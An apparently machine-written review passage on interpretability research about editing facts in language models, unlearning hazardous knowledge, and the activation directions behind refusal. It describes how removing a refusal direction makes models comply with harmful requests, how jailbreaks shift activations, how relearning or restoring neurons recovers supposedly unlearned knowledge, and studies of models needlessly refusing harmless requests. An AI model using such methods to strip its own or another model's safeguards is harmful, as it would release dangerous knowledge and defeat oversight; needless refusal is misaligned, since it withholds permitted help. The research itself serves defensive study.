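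He and colleagues examined how the choice of which layer to edit affects GPT-J's answers to two-step questions, such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" An edit can change the first step, so that the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower and the answer becomes France. It can also change the second, so that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain and the answer becomes Spain. They told the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. The last column shows how often the edited model still preferred the true answer for similar subjects, measured on CounterFact.

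| Layers edited | Reworded direct question (first-step edits) | Two-step question, first step edited | Two-step question, second step edited | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

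CounterFact edits succeeded at least 94% of the time at all of these layers when tested on the exact prompts used for editing. The choice of layer seems to matter little on that measure, though it has a large effect on the others.

Earlier work had found that models identify the intermediate answer (the building) in early layers and use it in later ones. A new first-step fact therefore has to enter the residual stream before the second step begins, while a new second-step fact has to be available late, so a single edit can't do both. An edit's location matters because it affects whether later layers can still use the new fact, and tracing the old fact doesn't measure that.

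Editing a late layer also makes the edit less effective when the prompt is reworded. He and colleagues compared the keys that the same subject produced in original and reworded prompts, and found that the cosine similarity between the keys fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. By the formula above, a reworded prompt receives less of the intended change when its key is less similar to the original.

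The last row shows the proposed remedy, which copies the edit into six layers. It raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. All the improvement came from edits to the second step, where the edited answer is also the final answer, while accuracy on first-step edits fell. A model that merely produced "Spain" too often would show the same pattern, and the drop in the last column from 76.3% to 17.0% suggests this accounts for at least part of the gain.

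He and colleagues found direct evidence of such overuse. When they edited the first step, the model often stopped there and answered "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". They also ruled out the intermediate answer and looked at the questions the model could then answer correctly. Before it was ruled out, the model had given the intermediate answer to 3.2% of these questions when unedited, 29.8% after an edit at layer 5 and 55.8% after edits at six layers.

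The benchmark can hide this problem. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) examined a version of MQuAKE, the main collection of multi-step questions, with about 3,000 cases. In 1,852 of them, an edited fact's new answer is also the final answer, so a model can score well by repeating it.

These failures alone don't show that ROME edits use an unnatural route. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) compares weight edits with in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. Both methods succeeded often on the edited facts but did much worse on multi-step questions, and the gap was wider in smaller models. Part of the difficulty must therefore lie in how models combine facts, and editing a different layer would not remove that part.

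### Many edits to one model

Studies from 2024, cited by He and colleagues, found that a single ROME edit could destabilise a model, and that long series of ROME or MEMIT edits made models forget other facts, at first gradually and then catastrophically. One repair, R-ROME, came from computing the key in the same way throughout the update formula, not from a better account of where facts are stored.

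Even with R-ROME, Datta and colleagues saw large losses in some models after ten edits in a row. With the layer chosen by tracing, GPT-2 XL's accuracy on edited prompts fell from 97% for single edits to 51%, while LLaMA2-7B's stayed at 97%. Choosing the layer by gradients instead raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy after ten edits to 83% but lowered Gemma3-12B's from 65% to 49%. These results are rough because there were only ten edits per dataset, but they don't suggest that one rule for choosing layers solves the problem.

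*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) studies the damage that edits cause in a two-layer transformer trained on artificial facts, where researchers can see how the model arranges all the entities it has learned about. The researchers edited the first MLP because tracing pointed to it. Datta and colleagues cite evidence that tracing scores poorly predict how much an edit distorts this arrangement.

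### Better accounts of storage

Editing at traced locations remains common. A 2026 toolkit by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*) restricts ROME and MEMIT to layers in a discovered circuit. Other recent methods start from a more detailed account of what the model does with a fact.

The strongest case for such an account comes from *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*. It argues that ROME changes where the model stores a fact but not the route by which later steps retrieve it, which leaves "orphaned facts" that the model can repeat but not reason with. Its method, MCircKE, edits a circuit that includes this route. On GPT-2 XL, MCircKE cut the gap between direct and multi-step accuracy from 49 points to about 25, and both kinds of accuracy rose. Scores on two tests of general ability changed little. However, editing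 more components might help in itself, so showing that the choice of circuit matters would require a comparison with edits to an equally large set of components chosen without it.

*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to rules instead of single facts. In GPT-J, the effects for a rule's formula and its description in words peaked in layers 2 to 4, while those for specific instances of the rule peaked in layers 13 to 15. The method therefore makes two updates, one to each group of layers. Its hypothesis about where knowledge is stored is more detailed than ROME's, but it also assumes that causal tracing shows which layers to edit. Hase and colleagues' result is a reason to test that assumption again by swapping the layer groups between the two updates.

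Other gains depend less on a theory of where facts are stored. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that accounts for which other facts should change with the edited one and which should stay the same. On 200 multi-step cases with LLaMA3-8B, it scored 9.4% higher than the strongest rival, and its lead grew from 6.3% on two-step questions to 15.8% on four-step ones. The method had the related changes as input, so its user must already know what follows from the new fact. The 2025 study of reasoning chains instead has the model work through the steps explicitly. This approach beat the best earlier method on multi-step questions by an average of 17.64%, and it held up better than most methods when several facts changed at once.

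The original approach has progressed more slowly. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reviews attempts to make locate-then-edit methods work on complex tasks and describes their performance as still unsatisfactory. It also notes that these methods are especially prone to associating the new answer too strongly with the subject's name.

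## Unlearning hazardous knowledge: choosing which parameters to change

A fact edit succeeds once the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if the old one is still stored somewhere in the weights. Unlearning is harder because it aims to remove some of a trained model's knowledge, such as a private person's phone number or ways of attacking computer networks, while keeping the rest.

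Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define the ideal result as the model that developers would have got by training from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model costs too much, so engineers approximate this by training the existing model further on two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains a sample of what it should keep:

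*total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss*

The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the forget set less likely. It easily ruins the model. A popular variant, negative preference optimization (NPO), slows the damage. The number λ sets how much the retain set counts, and so controls the trade-off between forgetting and retaining, since pushing harder on forgetting usually makes the model lose more of its other knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) gives a simple example in which making a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France also made it unlearn that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. There are many ways to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", including damaging the model's grasp of "capital".

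Localized unlearning tries to avoid such damage by changing only the parameters that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge. If the mechanistic hypothesis about where the knowledge is stored is correct, this should spare the rest of the model and also remove the knowledge more thoroughly, because no intact copy remains for someone to recover. Much of the disagreement about localization arises because researchers test only one of these predictions.

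### Hidden and removed knowledge

Ren and colleagues distinguish unlearning methods that aim to remove knowledge from the weights from those that aim only to suppress it in the output, accepting that the model may still encode it. They argue that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful answers. Whether suppression is enough depends on who has access to the model, since anyone who can download the weights can train them further and might recover the knowledge.

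*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of hazardous knowledge, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The test measures only a model's output. The paper also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a model to push its activations at one layer towards a random direction on text from the forget set, while keeping them where they were on other text. RMU lowered scores on the benchmark while preserving general abilities in areas such as biology and computer science. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression, although TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* called it a "mind wipe".

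A low score can't show which of them is right, so researchers add tests that try to recover the knowledge. The easiest is to ask for it in another form, for instance by turning a sentence-completion prompt into a multiple-choice question. If the model then answers correctly, unlearning had only stopped it from answering one kind of prompt.

Relearning is a stronger test. Deeb and Roger give an attacker some of the removed facts and check whether training on them brings back other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first ones. If training a model on one person's phone number restores another person's, the second number must still have been in the weights. The two sets need to be separate because, as Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, so a correct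 answer may come from the test itself.

### Editing where the model looks facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) made the strongest early case for localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They built on the familiar account of recall, in which MLP layers look up information about a subject and later components extract the answer. They suspected that causal tracing and similar methods mostly find the extraction components, because these methods rank components by their effect on the output. Changing those components would block one way of expressing a fact without removing it from the model.

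To find the lookup stage, they trained probes on a dataset of 1,567 athletes to predict from each layer's activations whether an athlete plays basketball, baseball or football. They chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few categories, they used path patching instead. They first found the heads and MLPs that write the answer directly, then the earlier MLPs that contribute most through them.

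They then fine-tuned the chosen components in three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, so that the models gave a wrong sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes. This replaces a fact instead of deleting it, but the tests check whether the true answer remained in the model. The lookup, output-based and random selections all had the same number of trainable parameters.

- When they asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form, only the edits to lookup layers carried over to any useful degree. These edits led every other choice of location by more than 40% in how often the model picked the new answer.
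- When they retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, up to 63% of the lost information about the other half came back after edits guided by causal tracing. After edits to the lookup layers, about 20% came back.
- Probes could still read the true sport from early layers almost perfectly after the output-based edits, and much less well after edits to the lookup layers.

The last result is partly circular because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and relearning results don't have this weakness. For those results, Guo and colleagues also edited random components and random MLPs as controls, and they reached the same conclusions.

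However, the relearning evidence comes from only one task, because no version of the edit allowed any relearning on CounterFact, and relearning was too easy when the edit covered every athlete in a sport. A model retrained on half of the basketball players can guess that the others also play basketball. When the edit covered a whole sport, most choices of location performed about equally, though the lookup layers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

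Guo and colleagues accept Hase and colleagues' finding about causal tracing, but they attribute the failure to causal tracing as a way of locating facts, not to localization in general.

### Random parameters as a control

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They treated each MLP as a sum of fixed vectors:

*MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ*

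Here each *m* is a neuron's activation and each *v*, called a value vector, is what that neuron adds to the residual stream. The hypothesis being tested was that a fact is stored in a particular set of value vectors.

Lee and colleagues tried to make two models forget a tenth of TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. They used three published methods to rank the value vectors by their relevance to this forget set, then updated only the top 10% with NPO. As a control, they updated a random 10%.

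They measured the results in two ways. The first uses extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest. They plotted forgetting against retention throughout the unlearning run and took the area under the curve, so a method can't score well just because its run was stopped at a favorable point. The second is TOFU's forget quality, measured when the model's general usefulness has fallen to 95% of its starting value. Values closer to zero mean the model is harder to distinguish from one never trained on the forgotten authors. Before unlearning, forget quality was −20.37 for Llama-3.1-8B and −21.10 for OLMo2-7B.

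| How they chose the value vectors | Llama, area under curve | Llama, forget quality | OLMo, area under curve | OLMo, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| By activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random choice came first in every column. Two of the three methods originally ranked something other than value vectors, so Lee and colleagues had to adapt them, which may have put them at a disadvantage. More importantly, the methods might simply have pointed to the wrong place. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves:

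1. They trained a model on the retain set only, letting all of its parameters change. This is the ideal that unlearning should recover.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors. Everything it learned from the forget set now depended on this region.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by updating the planted region and once by updating a different random 10%.

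The table gives the area under the curve for four unlearning methods, averaged over five runs. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent, and DPO uses the unwanted answers as negative examples.

| Unlearning method | Llama, random region | Llama, planted region | OLMo, random region | OLMo, planted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
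| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

No difference was statistically significant on either measure, and the smallest of the sixteen p-values was 0.31. Five runs are too few to rule out a slight benefit from knowing the location, but enough to detect a large one.

The methods may have been too indirect to benefit from the right location, since all four work from the model's output or from activations and never specify what each MLP should produce. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained each region to make every layer's MLP output match the ideal model's. The random region did about as well as the planted one.

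The formula for the MLP output suggests how this could happen, because it sums the neurons' contributions. Suppose the planted neurons add 3 to the score of a forgotten answer. Training can reduce that 3 to 0, or it can teach other neurons to add −3. Either way, the layer's output matches the ideal model's, but in the second case the knowledge is still there and the other neurons cancel its effect. Later training that weakens the cancellation would bring the answer back. Neither of Lee and colleagues' two measures would detect the difference, because both depend on the model's output and not on how easily someone could restore the remaining knowledge.

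Lee and colleagues' result therefore counts against the first prediction of localized unlearning, that changing the right location spares other knowledge. It provides little evidence about the second, that changing the right location makes removal thorough. It also doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' distinction between lookup and extraction. Lee and colleagues drew both regions at random from the whole model, so each included value vectors from early, middle and late layers. They were therefore comparing regions that do the same kinds of work, whereas Guo and colleagues compared different stages of recall.

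### Scoring localization against a known answer

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted knowledge on a larger scale and did test recovery. They point out that most earlier evaluations of localization are circular. If researchers use one attribution method to decide where a fact is stored, then score a second method against it, they learn only whether the two methods agree. LACUNA avoids this by fixing the location before training the model on the data.

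The knowledge consists of personal details of 1,200 invented people: email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. Boglioni and colleagues split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then trained the models further on a mixture of ordinary text and profiles of these people. Ordinary text could change any weight, but a profile could change only the weights assigned to its group. Three groups form the forget set and three the retain set, so the details to forget and the details to retain are stored in separate weights.

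The models kept their general abilities, with accuracy on standard benchmarks close to the original models'. A classifier did little better than guessing at distinguishing the assigned weights from the others (an F1 score of 0.485, against 0.438 for guessing), so an unlearning method can't easily gain an unfair advantage by detecting which weights were assigned.

Leading unlearning methods did well on the usual output tests, but Boglioni and colleagues report that none targeted the planted weights with non-trivial precision, and attacks designed to resurface the data succeeded. When they specified exactly which weights a simple gradient-based method should change, it erased the data more successfully than the leading methods and resisted those attacks.

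This is the best evidence that the right location matters for removal, and it agrees with an earlier result. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identified parameter vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

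The LACUNA experiment may still overstate how well localization works, because it plants knowledge about the people to be forgotten and the people to be remembered in different weights. A method that targets the correct weights can delete the first group with little effect on the second. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, every parameter had already been trained on the retain set before the forget set was introduced, so the planted region also supported knowledge that the model had to keep. Developers have no reason to expect ordinary training to separate the two kinds of knowledge as LACUNA does.

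Knowing which parameters store a fact may not show which ones are best to change to remove it. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted 36 synthetic facts through known sets of parameters. A score designed to find the storage site did so almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.981, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Yet the storage site was the better place to unlearn the fact in only 17 of the 36 cases. Always updating through LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of extra weights alongside the original ones, would have been the better choice in 35, regardless of where the fact was stored.

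Qian and colleagues instead rank parameters by what the planned update would do to them:

*score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / unspecific change*

The best choice of parameters also depended on the unlearning method. When they selected parameters separately for NPO and its close variant SimNPO, the two selections shared only about a quarter of their parameters. On LACUNA, their approach beat the chosen baselines in all six comparisons under NPO and SimNPO. Under a third objective, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, several fixed selections outperformed it.

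### Circuits that move during training

A correct hypothesis about where hazardous knowledge is located can become wrong as researchers act on it, because unlearning changes the network they mapped.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits through ordinary fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, drawing on 15 datasets. At each step they measured how strongly every connection affected the output, then compared the result with the starting point:

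*circuit distance = sum over all connections of |effect before − effect now|*

If one connection's effect falls from 0.8 to 0.3 while another's rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the distance is 1.0, although the total effect hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues also measured stability by finding the circuit in two samples of the same data and checking whether the connections ranked in the same order each time.

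Circuits moved during fine-tuning even when the model had little left to learn. Many of the critical components changed on a gender task that the model already got right more than 85% of the time, and further tests found the same movement on tasks that started at 100% accuracy. The attention parts of a circuit moved much more than the MLP parts and were less stable.

This complicates the usual procedure, which finds a circuit, freezes everything outside it and trains only the circuit. If training would otherwise have moved the task to new components, freezing those components prevents the move. Chen and colleagues argue that localization has seemed to work largely because researchers applied it to knowledge tasks such as fact editing and unlearning, where MLPs do most of the computation and the circuit stays roughly where it was. There is less reason to rely on a circuit found before training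 when a task depends more on attention, which Chen and colleagues associate with skills such as continuing a pattern.

Guo and colleagues' athletes and Lee and colleagues' fictitious authors both belong to the favourable kind, but hazardous capabilities may not. Answering a multiple-choice question about a software flaw is mostly recall, but exploiting the flaw over many steps probably also needs skills of the kind whose circuits move. Success at unlearning the answers would then be weak evidence about whether the ability to exploit the flaw can be unlearned.

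### Entangled knowledge

Knowing precisely which parameters hold unwanted knowledge also helps less if the same parameters hold wanted knowledge. Researchers call this entanglement and had long assumed it makes unlearning harder. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this assumption by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

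They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text. During one phase of training, training on biology articles updated only the reserved parts, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles with those parts switched off. The six models spent 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their training in this phase.

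Three measures confirmed that more of this training moved the models' activations on biology text further from their activations on other text. Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from every model with three methods, without giving the methods any information about the reserved parts. They compared how much the loss on the retain set had risen by the time the loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

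| Unlearning method | Damage to retained knowledge in the least entangled models |
|---|---|
| WGA | About a quarter of that in the most entangled model |
| RMU | About a quarter of that in the most entangled model |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower than in the most entangled model |

The last method fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. Its results overlapped within their margins of error. One RMU result was also out of order, since the model with 20% special training did as well as the least entangled ones.

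Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models. An obvious candidate is where biology knowledge is stored, because the procedure also concentrates it in a small set of parameters. But the unlearning methods had no information about which parameters these were, so the models' structure helped even without a hypothesis about where the knowledge was.

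The same idea can be applied without having to discover where a model stores knowledge. In July 2026, Anthropic reported on GRAM, a method that directs knowledge of dangerous subjects into removable modules during training. In a model trained on web text, code and scientific papers, separate modules stored knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed its subject about as effectively as never training on that subject, without hurting general performance. When the researchers trained the model on a small amount of malicious data, it resisted recovering the knowledge about as well as a model whose training data had excluded it. The claim about where the knowledge is located is true here because the developers chose the location during training. This doesn't help with models that already exist, which still need unlearning by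 localization.

### A low score with the knowledge still inside

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined 23 open models that other researchers had already put through unlearning. They concluded in November 2026 that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes the main comparison. The models scored close to chance on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in the WMDP benchmark while keeping their general performance. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

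The knowledge stopped showing in the score for two reasons. In the methods with the best scores on the standard test, some neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but stayed weak on other text. Their output acted as noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular kind of input. A training goal like RMU's, which rewards random activations on one subject and normal ones elsewhere, could easily produce such neurons. With other methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end, and the damage spreads to text on other subjects.

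In some of these models, restoring a small group of the altered neurons brought back lost answers. According to Inc. Russia, changing a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons was enough for partial recovery. Restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. This control supports the claim that a few neurons hide the answers, although a random neuron that unlearning had barely changed could not have restored much anyway. The control doesn't show that the facts are stored in those few neurons. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

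An engineer could therefore have changed the wrong parameters, seen the score fall to chance and had no reason to doubt the choice. The same mistake often does little harm when the goal is to edit a fact, because the model still gives the new answer the engineer wanted. In unlearning, the hazardous knowledge stays in the model and the test no longer reveals it. If the company keeps the weights private and has other safeguards, it has lost one layer of protection. If it publishes the weights because of the score, other people can try to recover the knowledge by looking for the altered neurons or retraining the model, and the company can't recall the copies.

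A low score on the WMDP benchmark is much weaker evidence of safety after unlearning than it is for a model that nobody has trained to score low. Unlearning rewards any change that lowers the score, including the growth of a few noisy neurons. When the benchmark appeared, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told TIME that a sufficiently low score made it "very likely" that a system was safe. That may be reasonable for a model that hasn't been through unlearning or other training to lower its score.

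The 14 models are not necessarily dangerous, because Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of them could help someone carry out an attack. The comparison also doesn't prove that the other nine had lost the knowledge, which might come back through relearning. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap also suspect that a method that really erased the information might score badly on today's tests. Knowledge of cyberattacks overlaps with ordinary knowledge of computers, so erasing it would damage that ordinary knowledge too, and the tests penalise that damage. A developer who picks the method with the best scores may therefore be picking the one that hides the knowledge best.

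## Refusal: a single direction standing in for a more complex mechanism

Developers who can't remove hazardous knowledge from a model can still train it to refuse requests for that knowledge. According to a 2024 hypothesis, one direction in a chat model's activations governs whether the model refuses. The direction is easy to find, and steering along it works well, so researchers soon used it to make refusal more robust. Later studies found that refusal involves much more than this direction.

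### Computing a direction from two sets of prompts

Researchers usually find such a direction with the steering recipe from the opening section, known as the difference of means. For refusal, they compare harmful and harmless prompts at one layer and one token:

*direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts*

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Three harmful prompts give (5, 3), (6, 1) and (7, 2), which average (6, 2). Three harmless prompts give (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), which average (2, 1). The direction is the difference between the two averages, (4, 1). Its dot products with the harmful activations are 23, 25 and 30, and with the harmless ones 4, 9 and 14. Adding the direction to the harmless activation (2, 1) moves it to (6, 2), the centre of the harmful group, so later layers should treat that request much as they treat a harmful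 one.

The subtraction captures every difference between the two sets. Suppose only the first number affects refusal and the second represents the prompt's length. The harmful prompts in this sample happened to be longer, so the direction's second number is 1, which is unrelated to refusal. Steering along this direction would still work because it raises the first number by 4.

A difference-of-means direction can also differ from the one that best separates individual cases. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, in the small model it studied, the difference of means between refusals and wrong answers had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the direction a trained probe used to tell them apart. Identical directions would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The difference of means lay mostly along axes on which the wrong answers varied a lot among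 themselves.

### The hypothesis of a single refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the recipe to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a candidate direction at every layer and at each token after the user's instruction, then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best with little effect on other behaviour. Adding this direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful instructions. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

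The experiment shows that each model has a direction with these effects. It can't show there is only one, because the search kept the best candidate and discarded the rest. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say the meaning of the directions remains unclear. The "refusal direction" might instead represent harm or danger.

Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, supported the hypothesis. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four very different kinds of jailbreak all shifted activations towards the harmless end of the refusal direction. Resetting the activation along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests largely stopped the jailbreaks from working, without reducing the quality of the model's text. Applying the reset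 to every prompt would give harmless requests the same value as harmful ones, so it isn't a defence by itself.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that control refusal. They searched with gradient descent instead of averaging activations, and they looked for whole regions in which every direction has the required effect. Each region is a cone built from several arrows at right angles to each other:

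*direction = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative*

Each *b* is an arrow, and each λ sets how much of it to include. With two arrows, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. λ can't be negative because moving backwards along an arrow would weaken refusal.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, more of the directions had weak effects as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. Larger models may have more room for these cones, since the residual stream has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

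Two directions at right angles could still belong to one mechanism. Removing one leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers process the whole activation non-linearly. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction often weakened another in later layers, even though the two were at right angles. They therefore adopted a stricter standard, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions in each model came close to meeting this standard and still affected refusal, though each new one had less effect than the last.

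The dormant pathways described earlier are a concern here because gradient descent can find a direction that works only under intervention. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that changing the prompt alone could alter the activation along one of the independent directions. The model may still not rely on that direction in ordinary conversations.

Controlling a behaviour may take fewer directions than the model uses to represent it. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) look for the number of directions beyond which adding more does not improve control. For refusals on safety grounds, that number was one in two models, although several different directions worked about equally well. When models had instructions to refuse everything, including harmless questions about nuclear physics, even five directions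 did not reliably control refusal. Removing them had little effect in Llama-3.1-8B and made the text incoherent in Qwen2.5-3B.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the models they studied represent the judgement that a request is harmful separately from the decision to refuse it. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few markers added by the chat format. At the first of these tokens, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, mainly by whether the model went on to refuse.

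The difference of means at each token gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, whose cosine similarity averaged about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless instructions. In Llama 3, refusal rates reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. Someone who measured only refusals would have concluded that the two directions had the same function.

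To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have the same function, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. If the directions had the same function, steering along either should push the answer the same way. Steering along the harmfulness direction switched the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

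The distinction helps with needless refusals. When Llama 2 refused a harmless request, its activations at the first token usually still placed the request among the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues turned this signal into a filter called Latent Guard, which needs only 200 example prompts and no second model. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. The table shows how often each classified a request correctly:

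| Requests the chat model had handled wrongly | Filter | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Llama Guard 3 | 84.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmless but refused | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| Harmful but accepted | Llama Guard 3 | 45.5% | 37.3% | 59.4% |
| Harmful but accepted | Latent Guard | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

Latent Guard did better in five of the six comparisons. The harmfulness signal also barely changed when further training made the models accept harmful requests, so the filter could still flag them. The single-direction hypothesis gives no reason to look for such a signal, because it doesn't distinguish a model that has misjudged a request from one that has judged it correctly but responded wrongly.

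Other influences on refusal act before the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a "compliant persona" direction that reduces refusal. If it worked by cancelling the refusal direction, the two directions should be nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity near −1. The measured values were −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

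Most of this research concerns refusals of harmful requests, but chat models also decline requests for other reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven sets of prompts. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give. Two concern the model's limits, such as requests for unsupported media or questions that treat it as a person. Two contain incomplete or unanswerable requests, and the last comes from a benchmark that tests for needless refusals.

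They computed a difference of means for each set in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Different samples of the same kind of prompt gave almost the same direction (average similarities were 0.96 to 0.99), so sampling noise can't explain the differences between kinds. In Gemma-2-9B, similarities between kinds ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were nearly the same, while those for incomplete requests and needless refusals were almost at right angles. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals of impossible or unclear requests formed another.

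Steering along these directions had much more uniform effects. Joad and colleagues tested every direction on the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The non-safety directions needed more strength, but the trade-off was similar once the strengths were matched. The table shows five directions in Gemma at strengths that made the model refuse about two thirds of the harmless prompts:

| Prompts used to compute the direction | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
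|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Unsupported requests | 60 | 95% | 69% |
| No determinable answer | 60 | 98% | 71% |

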